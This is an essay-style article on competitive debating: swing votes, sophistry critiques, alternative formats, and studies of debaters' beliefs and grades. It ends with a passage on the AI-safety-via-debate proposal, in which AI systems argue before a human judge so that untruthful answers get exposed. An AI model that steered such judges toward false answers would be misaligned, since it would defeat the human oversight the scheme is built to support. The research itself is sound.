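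The best-known swing vote was held at a conference in San Francisco in February 2019, when IBM's Project Debater argued against Harish Natarajan that governments should subsidise preschools. Project Debater was a computer system that built speeches from a large archive of articles and delivered them in a synthetic voice. Natarajan was one of the most successful debaters of his generation. Hobart and William Smith Colleges list him as champion and top speaker of the 2013 Round Robin, the year before Barnes's study. Each side had fifteen minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute reply and a two-minute summary.

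| | For subsidies (Project Debater) | Against (Natarajan) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| After the debate | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Change | −17 | +17 | 0 |

The same listeners, after hearing ten minutes from each side, produced different winners depending on the measure. Natarajan won on the swing in votes. If the final vote had decided the result, Project Debater would have won by more than two to one. The organisers also asked which side had done more to enrich the audience's knowledge, and 58 per cent chose Project Debater, while 20 per cent chose Natarajan.

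A swing is a net figure. At least 17 per cent of the audience must have changed their vote, and if some people moved towards subsidies, more than 17 per cent moved away from them. Project Debater could have gained at most 21 points because 79 per cent already agreed with it, while Natarajan could have gained up to 87. People who already favoured subsidies had probably heard the main arguments for them, so his objections were more likely to be new to them. A BP judge tries to remove both effects by assessing the debate as a listener with no prior view would.

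A swing can also have causes other than the speeches. Some people in San Francisco may have started to doubt the policy just from thinking about it for half an hour, and some may have been reacting to the novelty of a machine. Organisers could check for the effect of thinking time by asking a similar group to vote twice without hearing the debate. Voters can also game the count, since a supporter who claims to be undecided at the start adds a vote to her side's swing when she votes for it at the end. In a four-team debate, a vote on the motion can't rank the two teams on the same side.

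## Whether arguing an assigned side is sophistry

Critics of competitive debating have long called it a school of sophistry. Their case has four premises:

1. Debaters argue for sides they did not choose and may think wrong.
2. Judges decide who argued better and ignore which side is right.
3. People acquire the habits that win them rewards.
4. Debaters carry those habits into public life.

The critics conclude that debating produces people who can argue for anything and don't much care whether it is true. Nobody disputes the first two premises, which describe the rules, but people disagree about whether those rules do any harm. The other two premises are claims about how debating affects people. Even if all four are correct, the conclusion follows only if debaters acquire a habit of indifference to truth. They might instead acquire the habit of looking for the best case on the other side.

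### Plato and the probable

The sophists were teachers who travelled between Greek cities in the fifth century BC and charged for lessons, often in public speaking. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment they had refused from his brother, a doctor. Socrates gets him to admit that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only among people who know no medicine. Socrates then calls oratory a kind of flattery that imitates justice as cookery imitates medicine. He says a cook would beat a doctor in a contest about food if the judges were children.

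Another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, has an example closer to debating, which Socrates attributes to Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric. A weak but brave man beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak. Tisias advises that neither should tell the truth in court. The coward should say that several men attacked him, to hide his cowardice. The weak man should say that the two of them were alone, and ask how someone so weak could have attacked someone so strong. Tisias thinks a speaker should aim at what is probable, because that is what juries believe.

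A judge in a British Parliamentary round would have to credit the weak man's defence unless an opponent answered it well, because it is plausible and he gives a reason for it. WUDC's manual says that the ordinary intelligent voter isn't convinced by sophistry, but she can't detect a lie that fits everything she knows.

The best reply to Plato is that judges have to ignore which side is right. Judges disagree about issues like the minimum wage, as other people do. If they voted for the side they agreed with, students would learn to find out what their judges believed and repeat it, which is what Plato meant by flattery. Judges who reward reasons at least make students look for good ones. An assigned side usually has several good arguments, and experienced debaters rarely try to make a bad argument look good when they could use a better one.

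Some people who have worked in debating still think that judges reward the wrong things. Iain Brassington, who used to help with contests, complained on a BMJ blog in 2016 that a shoddy argument from a good speaker might beat a good argument from a diffident one. Adam Torson, an American coach of Lincoln-Douglas debating, wrote in *Debate and the Virtue of Intellectual Integrity* (Rostrum, 2013) that strategy too often "devolves into sophistry". His examples include quoting authors out of context so that they seem to mean the same thing by a term, explaining an argument so vaguely that the speaker can change it later, and hiding traps in a dense introduction, hoping the opponent will miss one. He objects that the debater then wins because the opponent slipped up, or because the judge was too embarrassed to admit that she hadn't followed.

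None of these tricks depends on assigned sides. A student who believed in her side could use all of them, and might feel more justified in doing so. So Torson doesn't want to abolish side-switching, or even fast speaking. He asks judges to give lower speaker points for deliberate obscurity and to refuse to vote for arguments they didn't understand. He still wants judges to decide the result based on the debaters' arguments.

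### Saying what one doesn't believe

Theodore Roosevelt objected to assigned sides in his *Autobiography* (1913). He regretted not studying elocution at Harvard, but he was glad to have missed debates in which students argued whichever side they were given. He accepted that lawyers had to do this. On political and social questions, though, he wanted colleges to produce young men with ardent convictions on the side of the right, and he thought those contests taught them that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments.

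Roosevelt's objection is strongest if students already know which side is right. He mentioned colonial policy as one subject of debate, and he ardently supported American rule in the Philippines. A student who shared that conviction would have had a good reason to argue the other side.

Arguing an assigned side became a national controversy in 1954. The college debate topic that year was that the United States should diplomatically recognise the communist government of China, and most tournaments expected teams to argue for it in half their rounds. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, describe the reaction. The military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate the topic, as did a group of teachers' colleges and some schools in Virginia. The academies did not want cadets in uniform to speak against American foreign policy. Others feared that students who argued for recognition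 would become more open to communist propaganda. At least one debate director avoided the affirmative side because he thought his students might be mistaken for communist sympathisers and investigated.

Karl Wallace, president of the Speech Association of America, refused to change the topic, and the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow supported him on television. Most defenders appealed to free speech. Princeton's debaters called the bans "an ominous imitation of the Kremlin". According to Greene and Hicks, the public argument was mainly about whether students should discuss the topic at all, and only later turned to whether they should argue against their own beliefs.

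The speech scholar Richard Murphy raised that question in a 1957 essay, "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides". Greene and Hicks report his principle as "a public statement is a public commitment". To Murphy, a debate speech was a kind of public speaking, so the speaker owed the audience her real opinion. He objected to tournaments that required students to debate both sides. Some tournaments instead let a college send four debaters, two for each side, but organisers could run these smoothly only if they had equal numbers of affirmative and negative teams.

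Murphy's opponents answered that a debate is more like a laboratory, where students try out arguments. Philosophers would say that the speaker isn't asserting her side's conclusion. If she told a friend that the United States should recognise China, the friend could infer that she believed it. In a tournament, everyone knows that the organisers chose the sides, so nobody can infer her opinion from her speech, and she deceives nobody about it.

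This reply works as long as the audience knows that debaters are assigned their sides. The director who worried about investigations had good reason to doubt that everyone knew this, and recordings of speeches can now reach people who have never heard of the practice. Debaters could address this by saying at the start that their sides were assigned.

The reply defends a speaker's conclusion much better than her factual claims. Suppose a student assigned to oppose free buses argues that cities shouldn't abolish fares. Her listeners know that she may not believe it. But if she adds that a certain town cut a quarter of its bus routes after abolishing fares, they will assume that she read this somewhere. If she made it up, she has deceived them, and having to oppose the motion is no excuse, because the rules didn't require her to make that claim.

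The comparison with lawyers has the same limit. A barrister may defend a client she suspects is guilty, because the accused has a right to a defence and the court decides the verdict. But she may not knowingly present false evidence. American policy debate also punishes invented sources, but BP judges have no sources to check.

A barrister also has a client who needs her, and a debater doesn't, so debaters have to justify arguing an assigned side by what they and their listeners learn. Sadek, Oruç and colleagues, in *Towards a Munāẓara-Inspired Ethical Argumentation and Debate Model*, doubt that the lawyer's example helps. They think lawyers have a bad name because they are detached from the client's guilt, and that people who practise this detachment for long enough may stop caring about moral questions.

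### Belief in the debate itself

In 1966 Dennis Day replied to Murphy that democracy suffered from too much conviction, because "true believers" were rising to power. In Greene and Hicks's account, he thought the best protection was to require students to argue against their convictions, so that they would learn to express what others believed and come to value free and full discussion more than victory for their own opinion.

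Steiner and Panetta make a modern version of this case in *Policy Debate Training*. They cite Star Muir, who argued in 1993 that switching sides requires much more than speaking well, because a debater has to assess arguments critically to build the best possible case from the available facts. Steiner and Panetta add that students who know they will soon have to defend the opposite side have a reason to understand it. If students always defended the same side, as in the four-person teams, they would come to identify with it and see the other side only as something to discredit. They also cite the philosopher Robert Talisse, who argues that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them drift towards more extreme views.

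This case fits policy debate better than BP. A policy debater defends and attacks the same resolution for a year, so if she finds a weakness in her opponents' case in the morning, she may have to defend a case with the same weakness that afternoon. A BP debater gets a new motion every round, so she may defend free buses in one and oppose the sale of kidneys in the next. She still has to anticipate the arguments against free buses and listen to them for half the debate, but she may never have to make them herself.

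In "Lost Convictions" (2005), Greene and Hicks made a different objection to Day. They argued that Day had moved the student's conviction from the topic to debate itself, not that students should speak only from belief. A student could hold any opinion about China, but she had to believe that open debate between tolerant people was the right way for a democracy to decide. The paper connects this to the Cold War, when Americans pointed to free speech as proof of their difference from the Soviet Union, and to social class. Professionals claim authority partly by keeping a distance from their own opinions, and debating teaches students to do the same, which people from some backgrounds have more chance to learn than others.

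English and colleagues replied in 2007 that arguing both sides helps people stop seeing politics as "us versus them", and that the decision to keep the China topic may even have helped restrain Senator McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists. Greene and Hicks think this story is too heroic and treats McCarthyism and fundamentalism as if they were the same.

The history doesn't settle whether students should argue both sides, since a practice adopted for Cold War reasons may still be worth keeping. But it weakens the claim that switching sides requires nothing of a student's beliefs. Suppose the resolution is to lengthen prison sentences, and a student whose brother is in prison has to support it. Her opponent, who has never known a prisoner, can easily treat the subject as a game. Greene and Hicks report Lawrence Grandpre's related complaint that debaters use Black suffering as a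 reason for or against a policy without having to face it as a reality. White students can even use arguments from Black radical writers to beat the Black students those arguments were meant to help.

Some American teams have responded by refusing to defend the resolution and criticising debating itself instead. Their critics answer that when a student makes her own experience the argument, opponents can hardly dispute it. Greene and Hicks see the refusal mainly as a dispute about which arguments belong in a debate, but they note that a team can also use it simply as a tactic to win.

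### From the tournament to politics

In October 2019, the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian asked in the New York Times, "Are School Debate Competitions Bad for Our Political Discourse?" They argued that debaters start with a conclusion and look for reasons to support it, which they called "reasoning with an agenda", whereas people who deliberate look at the reasons before reaching a conclusion. They also objected that debaters never have to ask what they believe or should believe. They named politicians and advisers from both American parties who had debated, including Richard Nixon, Ted Cruz, Bill Clinton and Elizabeth Warren.

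Robert Prentice answered them for Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website. He pointed out that the list proves nothing without a comparison, because Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, whom he counts as non-debaters, are not obviously less partisan. He blamed partisanship on the self-serving bias, people's tendency to collect, interpret and remember information in ways that suit them. Even a proper comparison would be hard to interpret, since people who enjoy arguing are probably more likely to take up both debating and politics.

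Prentice also argued that students who have defended every argument on both sides for a season know exactly what they believe and know that they should be open-minded. But he conceded that the self-serving bias may cause them to ignore this knowledge. This is a large concession because Ellis and Hovagimian were worried about how debaters behave when they have something at stake. Knowing how to build a case for any conclusion may help a debater spot her own rationalisations, but it may instead help her produce them.

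Former debaters report both good and bad effects. John Ehrett, an American lawyer who won a national speaking award at school, describes the bad ones in *Against Competitive Debate*, published in Athwart. At university he found that he could get good marks by making claims too modest to need much defence and citing an authority the teacher would respect, such as Hayek in economics or Plato in political theory. He was trying to win rather than answer the question, and says it took him years to learn to write what he really believed. He quotes the novelist Sally Rooney, once a leading university debater, who suspected that faking conviction had taught her to "hide my ambition behind concern".

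Other former debaters say that debating made them more modest about their opinions, since they can immediately think of an objection to any policy they favour. They also say that it taught them to tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and so to stop assuming that political opponents have bad motives. Both kinds of story come from people looking back on their own youth, and can't show what the writer would have been like without debating. Plenty of students who never debated also learn to tell teachers what they want to hear. Researchers have tried to measure the effects directly by testing debaters' reasoning and asking about their beliefs.

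Critics and defenders also disagree about what debaters learn from winning. Gascón cites the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini's view that people who argue to find a winner may come to admire steadfastness, arrogance and cockiness. Boyd (2026) makes a similar point about obstinacy. Sometimes the most reasonable response to an argument is to change one's mind, but in a debate that counts as losing.

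Steiner and Panetta reply that judges also reward listening. A debater who doesn't follow her opponents' arguments closely, take notes and respond to them directly will probably lose. They add that Ellis and Hovagimian looked only at the competition and missed the months of research and team meetings, where students can and do change their opinions. But a debater can listen closely without being open to persuasion. Sadek and colleagues suggest that debaters who argue assigned positions listen for familiar arguments they can use. Teams may discuss a topic honestly in their meetings, but judges reward only what they do in competition.

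Side-switching partly answers Boyd. A debater has to give up a position when the draw puts her on the other side, so she doesn't learn to cling to one opinion. But she switches because the organisers told her to. During the round she has little reason to admit that an opponent has convinced her, so she gets no practice at changing her mind because of an argument.

### What critics would reward instead

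Aktar, Üzelgün and colleagues, in *An Overview and Comparison of Contemporary Debate Formats*, write that debate communities constantly revise their formats in search of more constructive exchanges. Gascón suggests a fairly small change, giving teams points for finding agreement with their opponents. He also mentions debates with three positions, because two-sided debates encourage the assumption that every issue has exactly two sides. Steiner and Panetta would reply that policy debate already avoids this. On a resolution to legalise recreational drugs, the negative can offer a different way of legalising them, so the teams agree about the aim and argue about the method.

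Other critics want a different kind of contest.

Ellis and Hovagimian prefer the Ethics Bowl, in which the organisers give teams a case and a question about it but don't assign positions. One team presents its answer and another comments on it. Neither team has to argue for or against a proposal, and the commenting team may agree with the presenters and point out something they overlooked. On a minimum wage case, for example, the presenters could support a rise for large employers only. The commenting team could accept this and ask what would happen to workers at those employers' small suppliers.

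Ethics Bowl judges look for thoughtful deliberation. One Ethics Bowl for university teachers said it would mark teams down for rhetoric, spin, aggression and clever rationalisation, and judge them on active listening, flexibility, collaboration and analytical rigour.

Sadek and colleagues object that the contestants still want to win, and that many societies treat a cooperative manner as weakness, which may be a particular problem for women and members of racial minorities. Contestants also lose some practice in direct confrontation, which people sometimes need to work through a deep disagreement. They also quote the philosopher Katharina Stevens, who points out that cooperation can be a burden too. Someone with a lot at stake may be unable to help an opponent build a better argument, and it may be unfair to expect her to.

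If judges give credit for considering other views, students could also learn to fake thoughtfulness by mentioning three views respectfully and dismissing each in a sentence. Students who choose their own position may also pick the one they expect the judges to like rather than the one they believe. A BP team can't do that, because it has to defend the side it is assigned.

William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, proposed the anti-debate in 2017. *What Our Politics Needs Now* (Limberg and Barnes, 2019) quotes his complaint that debaters aim to defend a point of view "rather than to figure out what the truth is". In an anti-debate, participants state their views at the start. Judges then score them on the breadth of their arguments, their understanding of the opposite view, whether they are appropriately confident in their beliefs, and their willingness to change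 their minds.

Limberg and Barnes also propose their own scoring scheme for political candidates. In their example, Andrew Yang explains his proposal for a universal basic income to Elizabeth Warren. She gains two points for two questions that help her understand it and loses one for a question that attacks it. She can't object until Yang confirms that she has understood him, and he must then show that he understands her objections. Next, they try to solve the problems together. They earn a point for reaching a more nuanced agreement on one, and Yang loses a point for proposing to agree to disagree about another. If both reach a set number of points, both win, and the one with more points is the most valuable player.

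These rules reward people for admitting uncertainty, which ordinary debates rarely do. But each could go wrong. A question that exposes a fatal flaw in a proposal may well be an attack, and Warren would lose a point for asking it. Yang might be right to keep disagreeing, but the penalty would push him to accept a compromise he thought was mistaken.

A participant can also fake a change of mind. Suppose Anna and Ben are each 60 per cent confident that a basic income would work. Anna says at the start that she is 90 per cent confident, then pretends that Ben's arguments have brought her down to 60. Ben says 60, hears nothing new, and stays there. Anna appears more willing to change her mind, although only Ben was honest. To score them on appropriate confidence, judges would have to decide how confident the evidence entitles a person to be. That requires an opinion on basic income, and debaters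 have spent decades trying to limit that kind of judge intervention.

MacAskill's defenders could accept some gaming in exchange for better habits. Assigned sides also arguably serve his own aim. A person who has to defend a position vigorously may think of arguments that would not occur to a neutral inquirer, so the audience may leave with a fuller understanding of the issue even though neither speaker was looking for the truth. Competing speakers also have a strong incentive to be clear, because an opponent will exploit any ambiguity. People could use adversarial debate to find the arguments and cooperative discussion to weigh them.

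Munāẓara is a tradition of disputation that Muslim scholars have practised for about seven centuries. It combines Aristotle's logic with rules of good conduct, and its purpose is to bring out the truth. Sadek and colleagues have adapted it for university debaters. One proponent defends the motion and one opponent mostly questions it, in turns of no more than a minute, so neither can build a long case before the other has tested its first step.

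The Munazara and Argumentation Ethics Research Center's *Preliminary Munazara Engagement Model* sets out a debate in three stages. The two sides first take up to ten minutes to agree on what the motion means, then argue for up to twenty minutes. In the last four minutes, each side assesses the whole exchange and may admit defeat or report a change of mind, but may not add arguments.

The opponent can question a premise, show that the conclusion doesn't follow, or argue for the opposite conclusion. Scholars disagreed about the best order for these moves and proposed three. Sadek and colleagues would let beginners try all three orders, require intermediate debaters to use the one above, which runs from the weakest challenge to the strongest, and let advanced debaters choose. For deep disagreements, they suggest checking first whether the conclusion follows, since the two sides are unlikely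 to agree on premises.

The tradition treats breaches of the procedure as vices. The examples in the table use the motion to make city buses free.

| Vice | What the debater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogance (*mukābara*) | Doubts an indisputable premise without giving a reason | The opponent denies that buses cost money to run |
| Subjugation (*taḥakkum*) | Insists on a claim without supporting it | The proponent only repeats that traffic will fall when the opponent asks why |
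| Usurpation (*ghaṣb*) | Argues against a claim that the other person has not yet defended | The proponent says drivers will switch to buses, and the opponent argues that they won't before hearing why they would |
| Hastiness (*ʿujūl*) | Argues against the other person's position from the very beginning | The opponent opens with a case for keeping fares |

Dropped arguments would matter less in such an exchange than in policy debate, since a person who hears one point at a time is unlikely to overlook it. The invented story about the town that cut its bus routes would also be less likely to succeed, because the opponent could ask about it at once. But if she didn't know the truth and the proponent lied fluently, she might fail to expose it here too.

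The munāẓara model keeps the practice Roosevelt and Murphy most disliked, assigning roles arbitrarily, so that debaters learn to understand several points of view. Sadek and colleagues would prefer people to argue for what they believe, because they want debaters to train their own characters. But they point out that organisers would then have to find two people who disagreed about each motion, and that people defending cherished beliefs might become more polarised. Their compromise is to assign positions to beginners and perhaps let advanced debaters defend their own.

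The authors also haven't settled how to choose a winner. They want to reward virtuous moves, or at least penalise the vices, but say a points system needs testing. They plan to rely on expert debaters and coaches for the tests, especially those from BP. These experts know how to compare arguments, though their training might lead them to reward the debater who would have won a BP round.

Gascón doubts that any such rules can make people virtuous. Open-mindedness depends on a person's motives, and someone with bad motives can follow a procedure perfectly. A debater who wants only to win will ask her questions in the recommended order if judges give points for it, and the judge will see the same questions in the same order as from a debater who wants to understand. Sadek and colleagues agree that following the rules is not enough, but hope that debaters who practise patience will eventually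 become patient.

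## What debating does to debaters' beliefs and reasoning

People who call debating a school of sophistry and people who say it opens minds are both making predictions about debaters, some of which researchers can test. A student who debates for three years may argue more skilfully, do better at school, hold more accurate beliefs or become more honest, but none of these outcomes guarantees the others. She could win a university place with her reading scores and still make up examples in debates.

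Researchers have studied debaters' school results more than any other outcome. They have studied the accuracy of debaters' beliefs less often, but with a better method, because tournaments assign sides at random.

### Coming to believe an assigned side

For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran field experiments at four international BP competitions. The first two were in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019. The other two, the Amsterdam and London School of Economics tournaments, were held online because of the pandemic. According to their 2021 discussion paper, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. Most were students, and on average they had debated for more than two years.

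Debaters are assigned sides at random, which lets researchers test whether arguing for a position changes what people believe. A politician may argue for a policy because she already believed in it. But if Government debaters as a group come to believe different things from Opposition debaters, the random assignment must have caused the difference.

The debaters answered a survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. In each round they answered two more, one after their fifteen minutes of preparation and one after the debate, before the judges announced the result.

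One motion was "This House regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". Debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. If true, this would help the Government. They also estimated the chance that Government teams had won at least half of the other rooms. The researchers left out each debater's own room so that she would rate the case and not her own speaking. Each debater also divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

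For the first two questions, accurate answers raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. If she gave a statement a probability *p*, her chance of the prize was 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the statement was true and 1 − *p*² if it was false. Someone who said 70 per cent would have a 91 per cent chance if the statement was true and 51 per cent if it was false. A debater therefore has the best chance of the prize if she reports what she really thinks rather than exaggerating in favour of her side.

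At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion gave the same average answers about the facts as those who would argue against it. After fifteen minutes of preparation, the two groups' average answers differed.

| Gap between Government and Opposition debaters | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the Government | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
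| Confidence that Government teams win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

Only the early gap in donations is small enough for chance to explain easily. The later confidence figure comes only from the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate.

Both sides moved about equally, so the seven-point gap means that a typical debater's belief in a fact that favoured their side rose by only three or four points, say from 50 per cent to 53 or 54. Laboratory experiments on people who argue an assigned side have found effects about five times as large on average. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect this is because experimenters pick unusually divisive issues and journals prefer large results.

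Debating did not remove the shift. Debaters did listen, since the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5 over the hour. But the gaps between the two sides barely changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a change that halved the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. At the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the opening factual questions the next day. The gap was still 80 per cent as large as straight after the debates, although everyone had since argued at least one unrelated motion.

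Raising the prize from five euros to fifty made no clear difference either. Debaters are also aware of the effect. When asked to predict it, the judges expected a 10.5-point gap in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8 points. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right.

Lopsided preparation partly explains why debaters' views shift. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they didn't fully allow for having looked harder for those arguments. The researchers estimate that this accounts for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs. Perhaps a student who has just written a speech about the harms of free movement assumes that the British public has noticed those harms too.

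Experienced debaters were less swayed on facts. The gap was about four points among those with more than the median years of debating, compared with ten for the rest. Experience made no difference on confidence. Practice may teach people to discount their own speeches, or people who are easily carried away by them may give up debating sooner. The study compared different debaters at one time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

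### What the shift costs in accuracy

The judges at the online tournaments answered the same questions as the debaters but had no side to argue. On average, the judges had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, and the debaters had a little under 66 per cent. Having a side therefore seems to have lowered the debaters' chances by three or four percentage points, though the judges may also have known more to begin with.

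Under the study's scoring rule, someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would have had a 75 per cent chance of the prize, whatever the correct answers were. Judges and debaters both did worse than that. The questions were hard, and overconfident guessing hurt both groups more than the assigned side hurt the debaters. The study can't show whether debating caused the overconfidence, because it included nobody from outside debating. Most people are probably overconfident about obscure statistics.

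BP debaters are assigned sides at random, so the errors from self-persuasion do not all push their beliefs in the same direction. A debater may become slightly too keen on free buses and slightly too hostile to the sale of kidneys. A lobbyist who argues for one industry for twenty years lacks this protection. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion may help explain why politicians are more polarised than the public and why salespeople come to believe in poor products, though they admit this is partly speculation.

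They also compared debaters by political leaning. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the Government side gave its convenient facts 4.6 points more credence than the others did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, and a similar political gap in donations also shrank. An hour of debating may therefore have reduced existing political disagreements, though it left the disagreement between assigned sides in place. This would make sense, because many debaters had just argued against their own politics. But the evidence is thin, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors shows that either fall could be due to chance.

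### School results

Students choose whether to debate, so studies of how debate affects schooling can't rely on random assignment. Those who join are often better readers and more ambitious, and would probably have done better anyway. Most of the research concerns urban debate leagues, which organise policy debate in American city schools. The studies differ mainly in how they account for this self-selection.

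In Chicago, Anderson and Mezuk (2012), in *Participating in a Policy Debate Program and Academic Achievement Among At-risk Adolescents*, compared students who had entered at least one league tournament with a random sample of students from the same schools who hadn't. In Houston, *Debate Participation Increases College Readiness* used propensity scoring to make the comparison fairer, estimating from each student's background and eighth-grade test scores how likely she was to take up debating. According to *The Debate Impact*, a page by the national association of urban debate leagues (NAUDL), University of Michigan researchers published the Houston study in 2021 in partnership with NAUDL and the city's debate league. Both partners have an interest in good results.

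In *Resolved*, published in Education Next, Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned report on Boston debaters they followed from 2007–08 to 2016–17. They compared debaters' test scores in the years they debated with their own scores in the years they didn't. For graduation and college entry, they compared debaters with similar students at schools that had no debate team.

| City | Debaters | Test results | Graduation |
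|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2,449 | ACT (a college entrance test, out of 36): reading +1.6, English +1.4, science +1.0, maths +0.6 | "3.1 times more likely" |
| Houston | 1,145 | SAT (another entrance test, 800 per section): reading and writing +57, maths +52 | Not in the main results |
| Boston | 3,515 | State reading tests: +0.13 standard deviations; little effect in maths | 80% against 68% |

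CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews social programmes and rates the Chicago league "promising", reports that debaters were 3.1 times as likely to graduate as other students. This most likely means that they had 3.1 times the odds of graduating, because the researchers used logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios. If half of the other students graduated, 3.1 times the odds would give debaters a graduation rate of about 76 per cent, while 3.1 times the probability would give an impossible 155 per cent. By the same measure, the Boston debaters had about 1.9 times the odds of the students they were compared with.

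The difference between the cities may come partly from the choice of comparison students. The Chicago researchers compared debaters with classmates who could have joined and didn't. They adjusted for sex, age and the risk of dropping out, which was already lower among the debaters, but they couldn't adjust for things schools don't record, such as a parent insisting that her daughter join. The Boston comparison students had no debate team they could have joined. The Boston debaters were still volunteers, though, and Schueler and Larned accept that selection might explain some or all of the effect on college entry. In their study, 53 per cent of debaters entered college, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

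Education Week (2009) reported an earlier analysis of the Chicago league by the epidemiologist Briana Mezuk, which found that students who debated more gained more. This may not mean that debating caused the gains, because students who are doing well at school, and whose families can spare them at weekends, are also the ones who keep going to tournaments.

Comparing a student with herself over time controls for whatever stays the same about her, such as a bookish family, but not for changes in her. A student who gets serious about school and joins the debate team at the same time will show a rise in reading scores that debating didn't cause. Schueler and Larned answer that such a student should also improve in maths, and the Boston debaters hardly did. This is a good check, although it would miss a student who had become interested in politics and so was reading more.

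The same check casts doubt on the Houston results, because debaters there were ahead in maths by almost as much as in reading. Policy debate involves some arithmetic, and students who enjoy school more may work harder at everything, but debate seems unlikely to teach much algebra. The Houston method probably left some of the original differences between students in place, which would have affected the reading result too.

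The Boston reading gain is therefore the most believable of these results. It equals about two-thirds of a normal year's progress, which programmes for teenagers rarely achieve. Students who started furthest behind gained the most, with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations for the lowest quarter of readers compared with 0.10 for the highest.

### Skill in argument

Better reading is related to better reasoning, but they aren't the same. Schueler and Larned found that debaters gained 0.10 standard deviations on test questions about comprehension and analysis, such as finding the evidence for a claim in a passage, and 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. They take this pattern as a sign that debate develops critical thinking, and call for better measures of critical thinking.

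Mike Allen and colleagues looked at critical thinking more directly in a 1999 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. They compared several kinds of communication training, including public speaking classes and competitive speech and debate, and found the largest improvement among students who competed. Some of the studies tested students before and after training, while others compared debaters with non-debaters at one time. The one-time comparisons can't show whether debating improves critical thinking or whether students who are already good at it are more likely to debate. Before-and-after studies are stronger evidence, but students mature over a year at college whether or not they debate.

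Debate marks measure skill in argument too, as judges understand it, and in Pierson's data they rose with experience.

A critical thinking test can't show how someone reasons when she wants a particular answer. A student may spot a flaw in a stranger's argument about school funding and miss the same flaw in her own argument for a larger allowance. Ellis and Hovagimian had this worry in mind when they wrote of "reasoning with an agenda". The tournament experiments come closer to testing it than any school study, and they found that skilled arguers still lean towards the side they have been given.

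### Sophists and open minds

Debaters in the experiments came to believe a little of what they were about to argue. They reported these beliefs when money depended on accuracy, so they weren't just staying in character. If debating corrupts, the first sign of it in the data is sincere error. That should worry anyone who trusts speakers because they are sincere, but it differs from what Plato and Roosevelt feared, which was speakers who argue for things they don't believe.

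The experiments also don't show that judges' rewards caused the shift in beliefs. The shift had appeared by the end of the fifteen minutes of preparation, and every debater faced the same kind of judging, so the researchers couldn't compare people who would be rewarded for persuading with people who wouldn't. The rewards may still matter, because debaters whose opening beliefs happened to suit the side they later drew got slightly higher speaker marks. If judges respond to conviction, debaters could earn higher marks by coming to believe their side. But the difference in marks was only marginally significant, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirming.

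None of these researchers measured honesty. The payments in the experiments showed what debaters believed, not whether they would tell the truth when a lie might win the round. A researcher could test this by fact-checking the examples in recorded BP speeches, then doing the same at a tournament where speakers had been told that the organisers would publish any invented examples. A sharp drop in invented examples would suggest that debaters know when they are making things up and do it because nobody checks. To learn whether debating had taught them to do this, the researcher would also have to test them before they started debating.

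The evidence that debating opens minds has similar gaps. Shawn Briscoe, an American coach, writes in Education Next's *Intellectual Combat* that he has watched students change their views and, more often, learn to accept and empathise with people who disagree with them. He has seen many students over many years, but his account has the same limit as former debaters' memories of their own youth. The experiments support a weaker version of his claim. Debaters learned more of the other side's arguments, but the two sides' beliefs didn't move closer together within a day. The experiments don't show whether this knowledge makes people fairer to their opponents after several years, and Schueler and Larned list the ability to take another person's perspective among the things still to be measured.

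A fair test would need a league with more applicants than places, so that it could admit students by lottery and researchers could follow both those who got in and those who didn't. The Chicago league accepts every student who wants to join, so it provides no such comparison group.

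## AI systems rewarded for winning a debate before a judge

Critics of competitive debating worry that rewards for winning teach people not to care about truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper by three OpenAI researchers, proposed using the same kind of reward to get true answers from future AI systems that know more than the people who train them. A trainer can reward correct answers only if she can recognise them, and on a hard enough question she can't. She may still be able to tell which of two systems wins an argument about the answer.

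### Two systems and one verdict

Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks a winner. The judge's verdict determines the reward, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The two are normally copies of the same model, which trains by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. After training, users can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

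Irving and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only this one chain of objections and replies, not everything that matters to the choice, such as which place has the nicer beaches. If both systems chose their objections well, the one with the better answer should win.

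The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both systems is to give the true answer and defend it as convincingly as possible. In this research, an honest debater is one that argues for the true answer, whatever its motives.

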